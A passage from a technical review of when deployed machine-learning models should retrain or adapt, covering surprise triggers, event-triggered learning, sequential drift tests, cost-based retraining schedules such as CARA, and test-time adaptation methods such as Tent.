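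On every stream, the trigger updated 1.1 to 2.3 times as often in the quarter of segments with the highest errors as in the quarter with the lowest. But a trigger that adds up errors will necessarily do this, so the pattern is not evidence that the skipped updates were the useless ones.

The paper motivates waiting by arguing that a continuous learner copies noise into its parameters. Yet continuous updating had 0.3 to 0.5 percent lower squared error on all three noisy streams. The paper attributes this to drift so dense that nearly every observation carries useful information. The learning steps were also very small, and small steps average out much of the noise without any trigger.

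The stress stream suits selective updating better because it has long easy stretches, short bursts of corrupted data and, later, a lasting period of difficulty. The triggered version had lower squared error in 18 of 20 segments, but its overall squared error was only 0.1 percent lower, and its mean absolute error was 0.1 percent higher. It also saved fewer updates than on any other stream, because it updated at 98 percent of the steps in the hardest quarter of the segments.

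The researchers also ran the three versions on eight real datasets, including electricity use, weather and exchange rates. The versions had practically identical errors on most of them. Only two datasets, exchange rates and road traffic, contained substantial drift according to the paper's diagnostic.

### New facts and false ones

Waiting for more evidence works when bad data arrive in short bursts, but not when an article is false throughout, because reading more of it does not make the surprise go away. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) examines this problem in a system that lets a language model learn from documents it reads.

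The system computes the average surprise of the words in each passage and flags the passage if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using passages whose content the model has already learned.

The model then writes questions and answers about each flagged passage, with more questions for more surprising passages. Some questions cover background facts, and others cover the passage's causal claims or their consequences. For example, if an article claims that a protein binds to a certain receptor, one question might be whether the protein can bind to that receptor. The same model then judges each answer against its existing knowledge, without seeing the passage. The questioning stops if an answer about a causal claim or a consequence fails, but continues if only a background answer fails.

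Finally, the system trains the model on the flagged passages and the answers that passed. Where the questioning broke off, it adds a note that the claim is uncertain. It also adjusts a training setting so that, in theory, the model learns more from passages that passed more questions.

Choi argues that surprise alone cannot separate new content from corrupt content, because a real discovery and a plausible fabrication both differ from what the model learned in training. Choi tested this on 60 short science passages: 20 with familiar facts, 20 reporting real discoveries from after the model's training, and 20 with invented errors such as a swapped mechanism or an exaggerated number. The familiar passages had an average surprise of 1.25, below the threshold of 1.65. The new and corrupt passages each averaged about 2.2, and the system flagged all 40. Their averages differed by only about an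 eighth of a standard deviation.

The consistency check hardly separated the true new passages from the corrupt ones either. Fourteen of the 20 new passages (70 percent) passed every question, as did 13 of the 19 corrupt passages that Choi could test (68 percent). Suppose that half the flagged passages are true and half are corrupt, and that learning a corrupt one does as much harm as learning a true one does good. Training on all of them would then have an average benefit of zero, and training only on those that pass every question would raise the average per flagged passage to less than 1 percent of the benefit of learning a true one.

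The system trained on every flagged passage, whether true or false. Only the strength of learning was supposed to differ, but the results barely changed when Choi switched off the adjustment that controls it.

The same model writes the questions, answers them and marks the answers, so it will approve any passage that repeats one of its own mistaken beliefs. Choi therefore suggests having several models check each other. Choi also reports that the model often gives plausible answers from its earlier training instead of testing what the passage claims. Results can vary between runs. For example, one true passage passed one of its two questions in one run and all 18 in another.

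The updates taught the model some new facts. Choi asked it 21 questions about the new passages, 50 times each, and the average share of correct answers rose from 26.9 to 31.1 percent. Ordinary training on the raw text raised it to 29.3 percent. Choi counts clear gains on five questions and clear losses on three. The share rose from 6 to 48 percent on a question about the material underneath a new graphene semiconductor, and fell from 100 to 72 percent on one about keratin in teeth.

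The false passages did no visible damage. Accuracy on questions about them stayed at 42 percent with the gentlest training and rose to about 50 percent with a larger learning rate, a difference of one or two questions. The test was too small to rule out harm from false passages.

Training on a passage also makes it less surprising. After three rounds of training, 4 of the 20 new passages had dropped below the threshold, so the system would skip them next time. Choi sees this as a useful way for learning to stop by itself. But training on a false passage would also make it less surprising, and a surprise trigger would then stop flagging the error.

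A related design uses surprise to choose what to store. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, froze an image encoder and saved only surprising examples to a separate memory. A simple classifier on top of the encoder learned from periodic replays of that memory. On 1,000 classes of photographs, this rule halved the number of stored examples. Accuracy on the oldest classes was 84.2 percent, compared with 83.7 percent when the system stored everything, but both figures come from single runs, so the small difference does not show that the rule changed accuracy. Changing what the system replayed had a much larger effect. Replaying only the five most recent groups of classes reduced accuracy on the oldest to 41.2 percent, below the 65.8 percent the system reached with no replay.

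### Mutual Information Surprise

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, criticize the usual definitions of surprise. One definition measures how improbable an observation is, but when darts hit a dartboard at random, every throw is improbable and teaches the learner nothing. Measuring how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs avoids this problem, but that measure weakens as data accumulate, so a learner with years of data may barely register a rare and important event. Both measures also use only one observation at a time.

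Their alternative uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. If price and season almost determine a shop's sales, the mutual information between them is high, and if sales have nothing to do with either, it is zero. Mutual Information Surprise is the change in its estimated value when *m* new observations join *n* old ones:

$$\text{MIS} = \hat I_{n+m} - \hat I_n$$

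The estimate tends to rise a little as data accumulate, even if the true value stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a range of normal changes, which holds with probability at least 1 − ρ under their assumptions:

$$\log\frac{n+m}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{\sqrt{2m\log(2/\rho)}\;\log(n+m)}{n+m}$$

With 100 old observations, 10 new ones and ρ = 0.05, the range is about −0.27 to +0.46, and a result outside it counts as a surprise. The method needs at least two new observations because a single reading could be either informative or wrong.

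The system's response depends on the cause. If the inputs have become more or less varied, the system, which chooses its own measurements, changes where it samples next. If the outputs have become harder or easier to predict from the inputs, the system splits into two branches. One continues with the old observations and the other with the new ones, and the system discards whichever branch first raises another surprise of this kind. In simulations, including one of mapping changing air pollution, Wang and colleagues found that systems using this policy predicted more accurately than those using policies based on the older measures.

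The new measure solves the dartboard problem, since random throws contain no information about where the next one will land, but it doesn't fully separate noise from drift. According to the paper, extra noise and a change in the underlying process can both lower mutual information by making outputs less predictable. Splitting the system into two branches is a way to find out which happened. But the system keeps the branch that goes longer without a surprise, and it doesn't compare how accurately the two branches forecast the same cases.

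### Expected and actual performance

A model that includes the noise can predict how badly it should perform if it is correct. An operator can then ignore large errors that fit this prediction and react only when performance departs from it. Solowjow and Trimpe developed this approach, which they called "event-triggered learning".

In *Event-triggered Learning* (Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019), one device observes a process and another tracks it remotely. For example, a sensor in a cold store might report the temperature to a control room. Between messages, the control room predicts the temperature with a model. The sensor runs the same model and sends a reading only when the prediction is off by more than a set amount. Simulating the model gives the gaps between messages to expect if it is right. The system learns a new model when the actual gaps do not match the expected ones.

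A standard inequality gives the threshold. If no gap can exceed τ<sub>max</sub>, the chance that the average of *n* independent gaps differs from its expected value by more than κ is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\kappa^2}{\tau_{\max}^2}\right)$$

Suppose the model predicts an average gap of 4 minutes, the sensor always reports at least every 10 minutes, and the operator accepts a 5 percent chance of a false trigger. After 100 messages, learning starts if the average gap is less than 2.64 or more than 5.36 minutes. After 1,000 messages, a deviation of 0.43 minutes is enough to start it. Other versions compare the whole distribution of gaps, which can reveal a faulty model even when the average is right.

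*Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) applies the idea to systems that act. For example, a drone may have to hover in one place. Its controller uses a model of how the drone responds to its motors to keep a cost low, where the cost combines squared distance from the target with motor effort. The model implies a probability distribution for the total cost over, say, the next 500 time steps. If the actual cost falls outside the likely range, the system runs a learning experiment, fits a new model, and uses it to compute a new controller and a new range.

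The range is harder to work out for costs than for message gaps, because successive costs are correlated and have no upper limit. A drone that is off target now, for example, will probably still be off target a moment later. Schlüter and colleagues therefore derive the full distribution of the cost and set the thresholds to keep the chance of a false trigger below a chosen level. They report that the trigger distinguished inaccurate models from ordinary noise in simulations and on real hardware.

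They also argue against learning all the time. A drone in a steady hover produces data that barely distinguish a good model from a bad one, and a controller that keeps adapting to such data can become unstable. A separate experiment can move the drone enough to collect informative data, but it interrupts normal operation, so the system needs a good reason to start one.

### Tests for harmful shift

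A false-alarm limit for one test does not cover years of repeated tests. If an operator tests fresh data every week and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 percent. The operator can correct for the number of tests, but a simple correction makes real problems harder to detect.

The sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, compares two bounds. Before deployment, the operator measures the model's error on labelled data and computes an upper confidence bound for the true error rate. During operation, the test computes a lower confidence bound for the current error rate and revises it whenever new labels arrive. This lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can look at it as often as they like. The alarm sounds when

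$$\text{lower bound now} > \text{upper bound before deployment} + \text{tolerance}$$

Suppose the model got 10 percent of 10,000 labelled cases wrong before release. A standard bound puts its true error rate below about 11.4 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound for current error exceeds 16.4 percent. If the model now gets 20 percent of cases wrong, a standard bound calculated only once would need about 1,400 labelled cases to set off the alarm. A bound that has to hold at every moment usually needs more, although bounds that adjust to the variance of the errors can reduce the number.

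The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the total chance of error is set at 5 percent and the harm never exceeds the tolerance, the test has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising an alarm. It may still take a long time to detect a harmful shift. The guarantee also requires an error measure with a fixed maximum and, in its most general form, independent cases. The operator must also make sure the labels are representative. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment labels for those it turned down.

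When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent problem. If a model errs on 10 percent of its first 10,000 cases and 20 percent of later ones, its average error reaches 15 percent only after another 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. The usual measures of such a procedure are the average time until a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change.

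Another of their examples of a benign shift has two classes of points, each forming a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, with centres 4 units apart. One class makes up 70 percent of the training data but only 30 percent of the data after the shift. If the boundary stays where it was best for the training data, the error rate rises from about 2.1 to 3.0 percent, so a test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would almost certainly not raise an alarm. Moving the boundary to suit the new proportions would return the error rate to 2.1 percent, preventing about 9 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If updating takes few resources, it would be worthwhile even though the shift counts as benign.

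Without labels, a monitor needs a substitute for the error. One method that Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss uses outlier scores, which measure how unusual the new cases are. Other methods estimate the effect of a shift by assuming that only the inputs or only the class proportions have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that nobody can verify these assumptions, and that both may be wrong at once. During an epidemic, for example, a disease can become more common while its symptoms also change. Limiting how often the monitor falsely reports a change in the substitute does not limit how often it falsely reports harm.

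The model's own confidence can be a particularly bad substitute for an external detector. In a separate experiment, Mouchon taught a vision-language model 15 concepts, then asked about these and 15 others it had not been taught, some of them invented. An external detector ranked new concepts as less familiar than known ones 97 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ranking by the model's stated confidence was right 62 percent of the time. Ranking by the probability it gave to answering "yes, I know" was right only 29 percent of the time, because the model claimed to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones.

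### After a correct alarm

Even a correct alarm only shows that the model has become worse or performs worse than it should. If the hovering drone moves to a windier place, its cost rises and the alarm is correct. But like the umbrella seller, the drone gains almost nothing from an update. The best settings for this kind of controller don't depend on how strong the gusts are, so the learning experiment produces practically the same controller. The experiment also raises the expected cost, which stops the alarm even though the drone hovers no better than before.

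In other cases there is something to learn, but the available update does not capture it. *Black-Mamba* checked each real dataset for drift by comparing a reference model, trained on the early data, with a model trained on the first half of a later period. It scored both on the second half of that period. For exchange rates, the reference model's error in the worst period was more than 19 times its earlier level, and the newer model did better. Yet for forecasts 720 steps ahead, the squared error was 1.610 with no updating, 1.611 with triggered updating and 1.640 with continuous updating. The paper counts this as a success for the trigger, which updated at only 9 percent of the steps, but the triggered version did no better than the frozen one. Small adjustments to an adapter evidently could not capture what a newly trained model learned.

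The comparison with a frozen forecaster evaluates a whole policy, so it can't identify which of the thousands of triggered updates helped.

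## Replays of recorded data: when retraining repays its cost

An operator who has stored a stream's inputs and correct answers can evaluate single updates as well as whole policies. They train one model on each month of the record, run every model on all the later months, and save the errors. They can then calculate the cost of any retraining schedule by adding up the saved results. The difference in cost between two schedules that differ by one retraining is the counterfactual utility of that retraining. A search through all the schedules finds the best one in hindsight, and comparing a trigger's schedule with it shows how much was lost because the trigger had no access to later data.

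A replay assumes that the record would have been the same whichever model had been in service. This is reasonable for a small trader who forecasts electricity prices, but not for a bank that blocks suspicious payments. Fraudsters notice which payments get through and change their methods, so the record contains their response to the old model. A retrained model that catches a trick from last spring will look excellent in a replay because the recorded fraudsters keep using that trick all summer, when in reality they would have switched to another.

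### A cost matrix worked by hand

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) arranges the results of a replay in a matrix. Each row is a model, named after the batch of data that trained it, and each column is a batch in which it might serve. The diagonal holds the retraining cost κ, and the entries to its right hold staleness costs, the extra errors from keeping an old model. Both costs are measured in errors, so if training takes five seconds and κ is 150, the operator considers one second of computing worth 30 errors.

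Suppose that retraining the sales forecaster costs as much as 10 bad forecasts, and that a competitor arrives in batch 2. With invented staleness costs, the matrix might be:

| Model trained on | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch 0 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Batch 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch 2 | – | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Batch 3 | – | – | 10 | 1 |
| Batch 4 | – | – | – | 10 |

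Never retraining costs 2 + 8 + 9 + 9 = 28. Retraining only in batch 2 costs 2 + 10 + 1 + 2 = 15, retraining only in batch 3 costs 21, and retraining every time costs 40. Retraining in batch 2 prevents 23 bad forecasts at a cost of 10, so its counterfactual utility is 13. If retraining cost more than 23, never retraining would be the best schedule.

Four batches allow 16 schedules, but 100 batches allow more than 10<sup>30</sup>, so Mahadevan and Mathioudakis use dynamic programming. For each batch, this method compares every possible time of the latest retraining, adding the cost since then to the lowest possible cost before it. In the example, the lowest costs up to batches 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 10, 13 and 15. Up to batch 2, keeping the old model costs 10 and retraining costs 12. Retraining gives the lower total only once batch 3 is included.

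A rule that retrains when the current staleness cost reaches κ would never retrain here, because 8 and 9 are both below 10, and its total cost would be 28. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis use this rule as a baseline. Their method, CARA, tries many thresholds on past data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. In the example, any threshold above 2 and up to 8 produces the best schedule. One variant of CARA instead adds up staleness since the last retraining, and another retrains at a fixed interval. Both also use settings chosen on past data.

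In operation, CARA has to estimate staleness from labelled data, because the current queries don't have labels yet. It counts the model's errors on recent labelled data, giving more weight to errors on cases similar to those queries. It then subtracts the same weighted count for the model's training data. If prices change for studio flats but customers ask only about mansions, the estimated staleness stays low.

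Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on three artificial and three real datasets, at a range of retraining costs. Each dataset had 100 batches, and they used the first 25 to choose CARA's settings. The table shows how far each policy's cost exceeded the hindsight optimum on the real datasets. The two drift alarms are the Drift Detection Method and ADWIN, which compares an older window of data with a newer one.

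| Dataset | CARA (threshold) | Never retrain | ADWIN | Drift Detection Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity prices | 8% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

On the electricity price data, never retraining had a much lower total cost than following either alarm. The hindsight schedule retrained 2.4 times on average, while ADWIN retrained 20 times. CARA's lower costs came from retraining less often or at better times, not from higher accuracy overall. The abstract's claim that CARA is more accurate than the alarms held when the retraining cost was low. Averaged over all retraining costs, however, ADWIN was more accurate than the threshold version of CARA on all three real datasets, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

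One of the artificial streams exposes a weakness of the matrix. The boundary between its two classes never moves, and all the queries come from one small region, but the location of the labelled data shifts over time. Keeping the first model gave an accuracy of about 100 percent. The Drift Detection Method retrained 22 times, each time on the latest batch alone, and its accuracy was 85 percent. In the matrix, however, never retraining cost 170 percent more than the optimum. The staleness costs are only estimates, and the matrix sets them to zero for every newly trained model, even if retraining made the model worse.

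### Forecasting the error of both models

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use each model's measured error instead, so a bad retraining counts against the schedule. The cost of a schedule is

$$\alpha \times \text{number of retrainings} + \sum_{t} \text{error rate in period } t$$

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. With α = 0.1, a retraining lowers the total cost if it reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points for more than five periods.

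Regol and colleagues also prove that if two consecutive models never differ in error by more than *L* in any period, the best schedule over *T* periods has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) retrainings. For *T* = 10, *L* = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the limit is about 0.5, so the operator should not retrain at all. However, *L* is hard to know beforehand, and they concede that general bounds on it are too loose to help.

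The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster predicts how well the current model will perform and how well models not yet trained would perform. It fits a linear regression to the errors of past models. The inputs are the period the model's training data came from, the period in which the model serves, the gap between them, and a summary of how far the data have shifted. The method uses the spread of its forecasts to calculate a range of total costs for retraining now and another for waiting, and it retrains if the 95th percentile is lower for retraining. For example, if retraining has an expected cost of 1.9 and a 95th percentile of 2.7, while waiting has an expected cost of 2.0 and a 95th percentile of 2.6, the method waits even though retraining has the lower expected cost.

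Regol and colleagues tested this caution by comparing the method with a version that uses the median. The cautious version had lower costs on five of six datasets, and the median version did slightly better on the sixth, electricity prices.

The main experiments used five real datasets (electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game critiques and wildlife photographs) and two artificial ones. They compared the forecaster with the three variants of CARA and three drift alarms, each at two levels of sensitivity. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the forecaster had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets. Its lead over the best baseline was 18 percent on the wildlife photographs, though from only three trials, and less than 0.1 percent on the fake reviews. On flight delays, CARA's total cost was 0.5 percent lower than the forecaster's, a statistically significant difference,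 despite the abstract's claim of consistent gains on all seven datasets.

The results for electricity prices show where the forecaster still loses:

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA (threshold) | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN (more sensitive) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 2.39 |
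| Best in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The best schedule in hindsight never retrained when the retraining cost was high. When the cost was low, it retrained more than twice as often as the forecaster, and the drift alarm beat CARA. Small differences in this table mean little. At α = 0.9, CARA and the hindsight schedule both kept the original model throughout, so their costs (2.78 and 2.68) must differ only because they came from different trials or differently trained models.

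An operator also has to choose α, which may be hard to estimate. Regol and colleagues found that, on the game critiques, the forecaster's cost rose by more than 1 percent only when α was far from its true value. Setting α too high raised the cost more than setting it too low.

### When an update only partly works

A simpler rule, from the practitioner's article by Katz, is to retrain when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of retraining ("churn") divided by the cost of keeping a stale model ("bias"). If churn costs 2 and bias costs 10, the threshold is 0.2.

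This threshold applies when retraining removes the whole bias. If it removes only a share *s*, the expected benefit is *P*(shift) × *s* × 10, and the threshold becomes 2/(10*s*). The threshold is 0.4 for an update that removes half the bias and 1 for an update that removes a fifth, so the smaller update yields no net benefit even when a shift is certain. Right after a shift, there is little new data, so *s* is likely to be small. Waiting then gives the operator better evidence that the shift is real and more data to repair the model with.

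Retraining can also damage a model that was fine. Suppose the update removes half the bias after a real shift, but adds a loss of 3 if nothing has shifted. The expected benefit is 5*P*(shift), and the expected loss is 2 + 3(1 − *P*(shift)), so the threshold rises to 0.625. A better drift detector would estimate *P*(shift) more accurately, but the operator could not use it to determine which of these thresholds is right.

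The threshold is also sensitive to the costs. Katz recommends doubling and halving them to see whether the decision changes. If churn costs 4 and bias costs 5, the basic threshold is 0.8, and if they cost 1 and 20, it is 0.05. Katz also suggests assuming a higher probability of a shift around known events, such as product launches and policy changes.

### Learning debt

*Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining* (Katz, 2026) defines "learning debt" as the gap between the deployed model and one that had kept learning. For models that hold a probability distribution over their parameters, the debt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the continuously updated distribution and the frozen one. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A shadow model estimates the continuously updated distribution. If both distributions are normal with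 the same standard deviation σ, and their means are *d* apart, the debt is *d*²/(2σ²). If the deployed forecaster's mean promotion multiplier is 2.5, the shadow's is 1.6 and σ = 0.3, the debt is 4.5.

A model can have debt and still forecast well. If the shop runs no promotions this month, a wrong promotion multiplier doesn't affect the month's forecasts. Debt can also grow when nothing has changed, because the shadow model becomes more certain as it sees more data. If its mean stays at 2.5 while its standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of the deployed model's, the debt is 1.8, although both models make the same average forecast.

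The trigger in this paper converts debt into a probability that the model is stale and retrains when that probability exceeds churn/(churn + waiting). With churn at 2 and waiting at 10, this threshold is 0.17 instead of 0.2. The formulas differ because this one counts excess losses, measured against the best action in each situation. If retraining causes a loss of 2 whether or not the model is stale, waiting with a stale model loses only 8 more than retraining would. With waiting at 8, the formula gives 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2.

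Katz ran several policies on the same simulated histories, in 24 settings for each of three kinds of shift. The debt trigger cost less than retraining every ten periods in 15 of the settings with abrupt shifts, all 24 with gradual drift, and 17 with changes in the amount of noise. It beat the best of four fixed schedules, chosen in hindsight for each setting, in 10, 24 and 17 settings respectively. But it beat a trigger based on the running sum of the score gap between the shadow and deployed models in only 11, 6 and 9. A version that used ordinary monitoring signals instead of the exact debt beat the ten-period schedule in only 14 of the 72 settings.

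For abrupt shifts and changes in noise, Katz's scoring counts a model as repaired once it has retrained after the shift, however well it forecasts. But the shadow model keeps all its earlier data, so if a shift comes after 50 periods and retraining follows five periods later, only one-eleventh of the data describe the new conditions. The new model will still be mostly wrong, yet the scoring adds no further staleness cost. These simulations therefore measure how promptly and sparingly a policy retrains, not how much its forecasts improve.

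The same applies to Katz's replay of 104 weeks of Airbnb booking data, in which a payment policy change on 26 January 2024 abruptly altered how far ahead guests booked. Each week with a stale model added 1/3 to the penalty, and each unnecessary retraining added 2/3. Under the existing half-yearly calendar, the model was stale for 22 weeks and was retrained unnecessarily three times, for a total penalty of 9.33. The debt trigger retrained it on 8 March, after six stale weeks, and unnecessarily on two other dates, for a total of 3.33. A quarterly calendar would have totaled about 7.67. One shock is little evidence for the trigger, especially since anyone following Katz's advice to expect shifts around policy changes would have picked out this date without any monitoring.

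### Updating on a budget

Some systems have a fixed allowance for updates, such as a phone that may spend only so much battery on training. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, propose a policy for this case. It keeps an account *Q* of overspending, which rises with each update and falls by the allowance at every step, but never below zero. If an update costs 1 and the allowance is 0.1 per step, the policy updates when

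$$V \times \text{estimated gain} > Q + 0.4$$

where *V* sets how much accuracy matters relative to the budget. An update made when *Q* is zero raises it to 0.9, so the next update must clear a threshold of 1.3. After nine more steps without an update, the threshold is back to 0.4. The policy can therefore make several updates in quick succession after a severe drift and save resources afterwards.

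The exact gain depends on future data, so Piaseczny and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum of how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far and how much it has changed since the previous step. In practice, their policy is an error trigger with a threshold that rises after each update. Like other error triggers, it therefore wastes updates when the data only become noisier.

They tested it on streams built from image collections, where new kinds of image, such as sketches in place of photographs, gradually or suddenly replaced the old ones. Each policy could update at about 10 percent of the steps. Unlike the *Black-Mamba* experiments, these included policies that update at random or at regular intervals within the same budget, so the value of good timing can be measured. On PACS, with new images arriving in random spikes, the budgeted policy averaged 73.0 percent accuracy,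 compared with 60.8 for random updates and 55.3 for regular ones. On the digit images of Digits-DG, with slow waves of drift, the figures were 65.0, 63.6 and 63.5 percent. Good timing therefore helped much more with the sudden changes than with the slow ones.

Two other baselines, which also responded to rising loss, often left part of their budget unused, so a policy that beat them may have done so partly by making more updates. The main comparison did not include a policy that updated at every step. Piaseczny and colleagues assume that updating at every step would be best if updates used no resources, but in the single-parameter example it can do worse than freezing even then.

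### Choosing among several responses

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a controller with seven possible responses to drift. In arbitrary units, the costs are 0 for doing nothing, 0.05 for each requested label, 0.2 for recalibrating the model's probabilities, 0.3 for handing cases to a human, 1 for adapting the model on unlabelled inputs, 1.5 for returning to an earlier version, and 12 for retraining.

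The controller estimates the probability of four situations: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the right answers, and drift confined to a subgroup. A table built from past or simulated drifts lists the expected gain from each response in each situation. The controller weights these gains by the probabilities, subtracts each response's cost, and picks the response with the highest expected net gain. For example, suppose the probability is 0.3 that the inputs have changed and 0.2 that the right answers have. If adaptation gains 4 in the first situation, loses 3 in the second, and has a cost of 1, its expected net gain is 1.2 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If recalibration gains 1 in either situation and has a cost of 0.2, its expected net gain is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the controller recalibrates. Katz's simple rule cannot account for an update that helps with one kind of shift and harms with another.

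Drift2Act also checks the deployed model's error on a random sample of labelled cases. It adds a safety margin to the sample's error rate to get an upper bound, which Lamaakal and colleagues call a certificate. If the bound exceeds 20 percent, the system hands cases to humans and schedules either a rollback to an earlier version or retraining. The margin is wide enough that, with 95 percent probability, the true error stays within the bound in every period the system checks. But labels arrive 50 steps late, so the bound describes the model's performance 50 steps ago, and a sudden drift since then could go unnoticed.

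Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals (Camelyon17), a sequence of image styles from sketches to photographs (DomainNet), and an artificial data stream. A violation is a step at which the system's error exceeds 20 percent.

| Policy | Camelyon17: cost | Camelyon17: violations | DomainNet: cost | DomainNet: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
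| Alarm without response | 3.2 | 46 | 4.1 | 63 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 45.0 | 14 |
| Always adapting | 58.0 | 3 | 64.0 | 6 |
| Controller without certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 22.5 | 11 |
| Controller with certificate | 24.6 | 0 | 29.8 | 1 |

Without its certificate, the controller chose responses by their predicted gain and cost about a third as much as always adapting, but it led to more violations. An operator would prefer always adapting to this controller if avoiding one violation were worth more than about 10 units on Camelyon17 or 8 on DomainNet, which is less than the cost of one retraining. The certified controller did better than always adapting on both measures, with almost no violations and less than half the cost. Part of this safety comes from handing cases to humans, because the error rate counts only the cases the model answers itself. The main results do not include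 the share of cases handed over.

The certificate may also cost more than these totals suggest. By the published formula, if a model errs on 10 percent of the sample, it takes about 880 labelled cases to bring the bound down to 20 percent at the first check. At the listed price, 880 new labels would cost 44 units, but the controller's total cost on Camelyon17 was 24.6. Either the checks needed far fewer new labels, or the total leaves some of them out.

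## Experiments on image models that adapt while in use

Drift2Act can check its error only because someone labels a sample of its cases. An image model in a car or a hospital may run for months without any labels. Test-time adaptation lets such a model keep learning from the unlabelled images it processes. Most experiments use standard image datasets, often with added corruption such as fog or blur. The researchers have the correct labels, and the model's predictions do not affect the images, so they can fairly compare the adapting model with a frozen copy run on the same images.

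### Learning without right answers

The simplest method re-estimates normalization statistics. Each layer of a typical image network computes many features, such as the strength of edges in some direction. A normalization step then subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. A frozen model uses the averages and deviations stored during training. Fog weakens edges, so subtracting the old average leaves the edge features too low for the later layers. Computing the average and deviation from the current batch of, say, 200 images removes the part of the change that all the images share. These statistics last for only one batch, so this correction is not strictly an update.

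Tent, a method from 2021, also learns. After re-estimating the statistics, it takes one learning step per batch, which changes only a scale and a shift for each feature. The step reduces the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1. With two classes, let *p* be the probability of the first and *z* its log odds, which are positive when *p* is above one half. If the step could move *z* directly, it would be

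$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,p(1-p)\,z$$

The change always has the same sign as *z*, so it raises the probability of whichever class the model already rates as more likely. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a 70 percent probability of showing a cat. With η = 1, the step raises this to 74 percent. The step does not depend on the true label, so it would be the same if the photograph did show a cat.

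Tent can still correct errors because all images share the same scales and shifts. If most predictions in a batch are right, a change that makes them more confident may also correct some uncertain ones. If most are wrong, the same mechanism spreads the error, and the next batch starts from the altered parameters. A model that assigns every image to one class with complete certainty minimizes Tent's objective, because its predictions have zero entropy.

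In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues ran adaptation methods on very long streams of slowly changing corruptions. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a frozen model. Simply resetting the model to its original parameters at regular intervals did as well as the more elaborate methods or better. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 batches without a reset. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 74.4 percent at first and 76.4 percent when the noise returned 160 batches later. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because 256 batches is a short stream. Many newer methods avoid the problem by resetting the model after every image.

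### Gains and losses by condition

Guha Majumdar and Saha's main experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. This makes 75 conditions with 10,000 images each. In each condition, every method started from a fresh copy of the same network. The table gives average accuracy in percent at three of the five levels.

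| Severity | Frozen | Re-estimated statistics | Tent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Across all 75 conditions, Tent scored 13.3 percentage points higher than the frozen model, and re-estimating the statistics alone scored 12.2 points higher. This temporary correction therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of Tent's gain, and Tent's learning steps added about one point. The learning steps helped most where the frozen model did poorly. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, the frozen model scored 27.1 percent, re-estimation 63.7 and Tent 67.0.

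Re-estimation did worse than the frozen model in 7 of the 75 conditions, and Tent did worse in 6. All of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the frozen model was already right at least 90 percent of the time. The losses were small, for example 1.1 points for Tent and 0.8 for re-estimation at the lowest brightness severity. If Tent had lost 1.1 points in all six conditions, a perfect selector that froze the model there would have raised average accuracy by only about 0.09 points, so a fixed rule that always adapts is hard to beat on this benchmark.

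The third method, EATA, takes Tent's step only on images that the model is certain enough about and that differ enough from earlier ones. In this experiment its accuracy differed from that of plain re-estimation by an average of only 0.09 points, so the filter had prevented almost all learning. Guha Majumdar and Saha used their own version of EATA, and the original may behave differently.

### One image at a time

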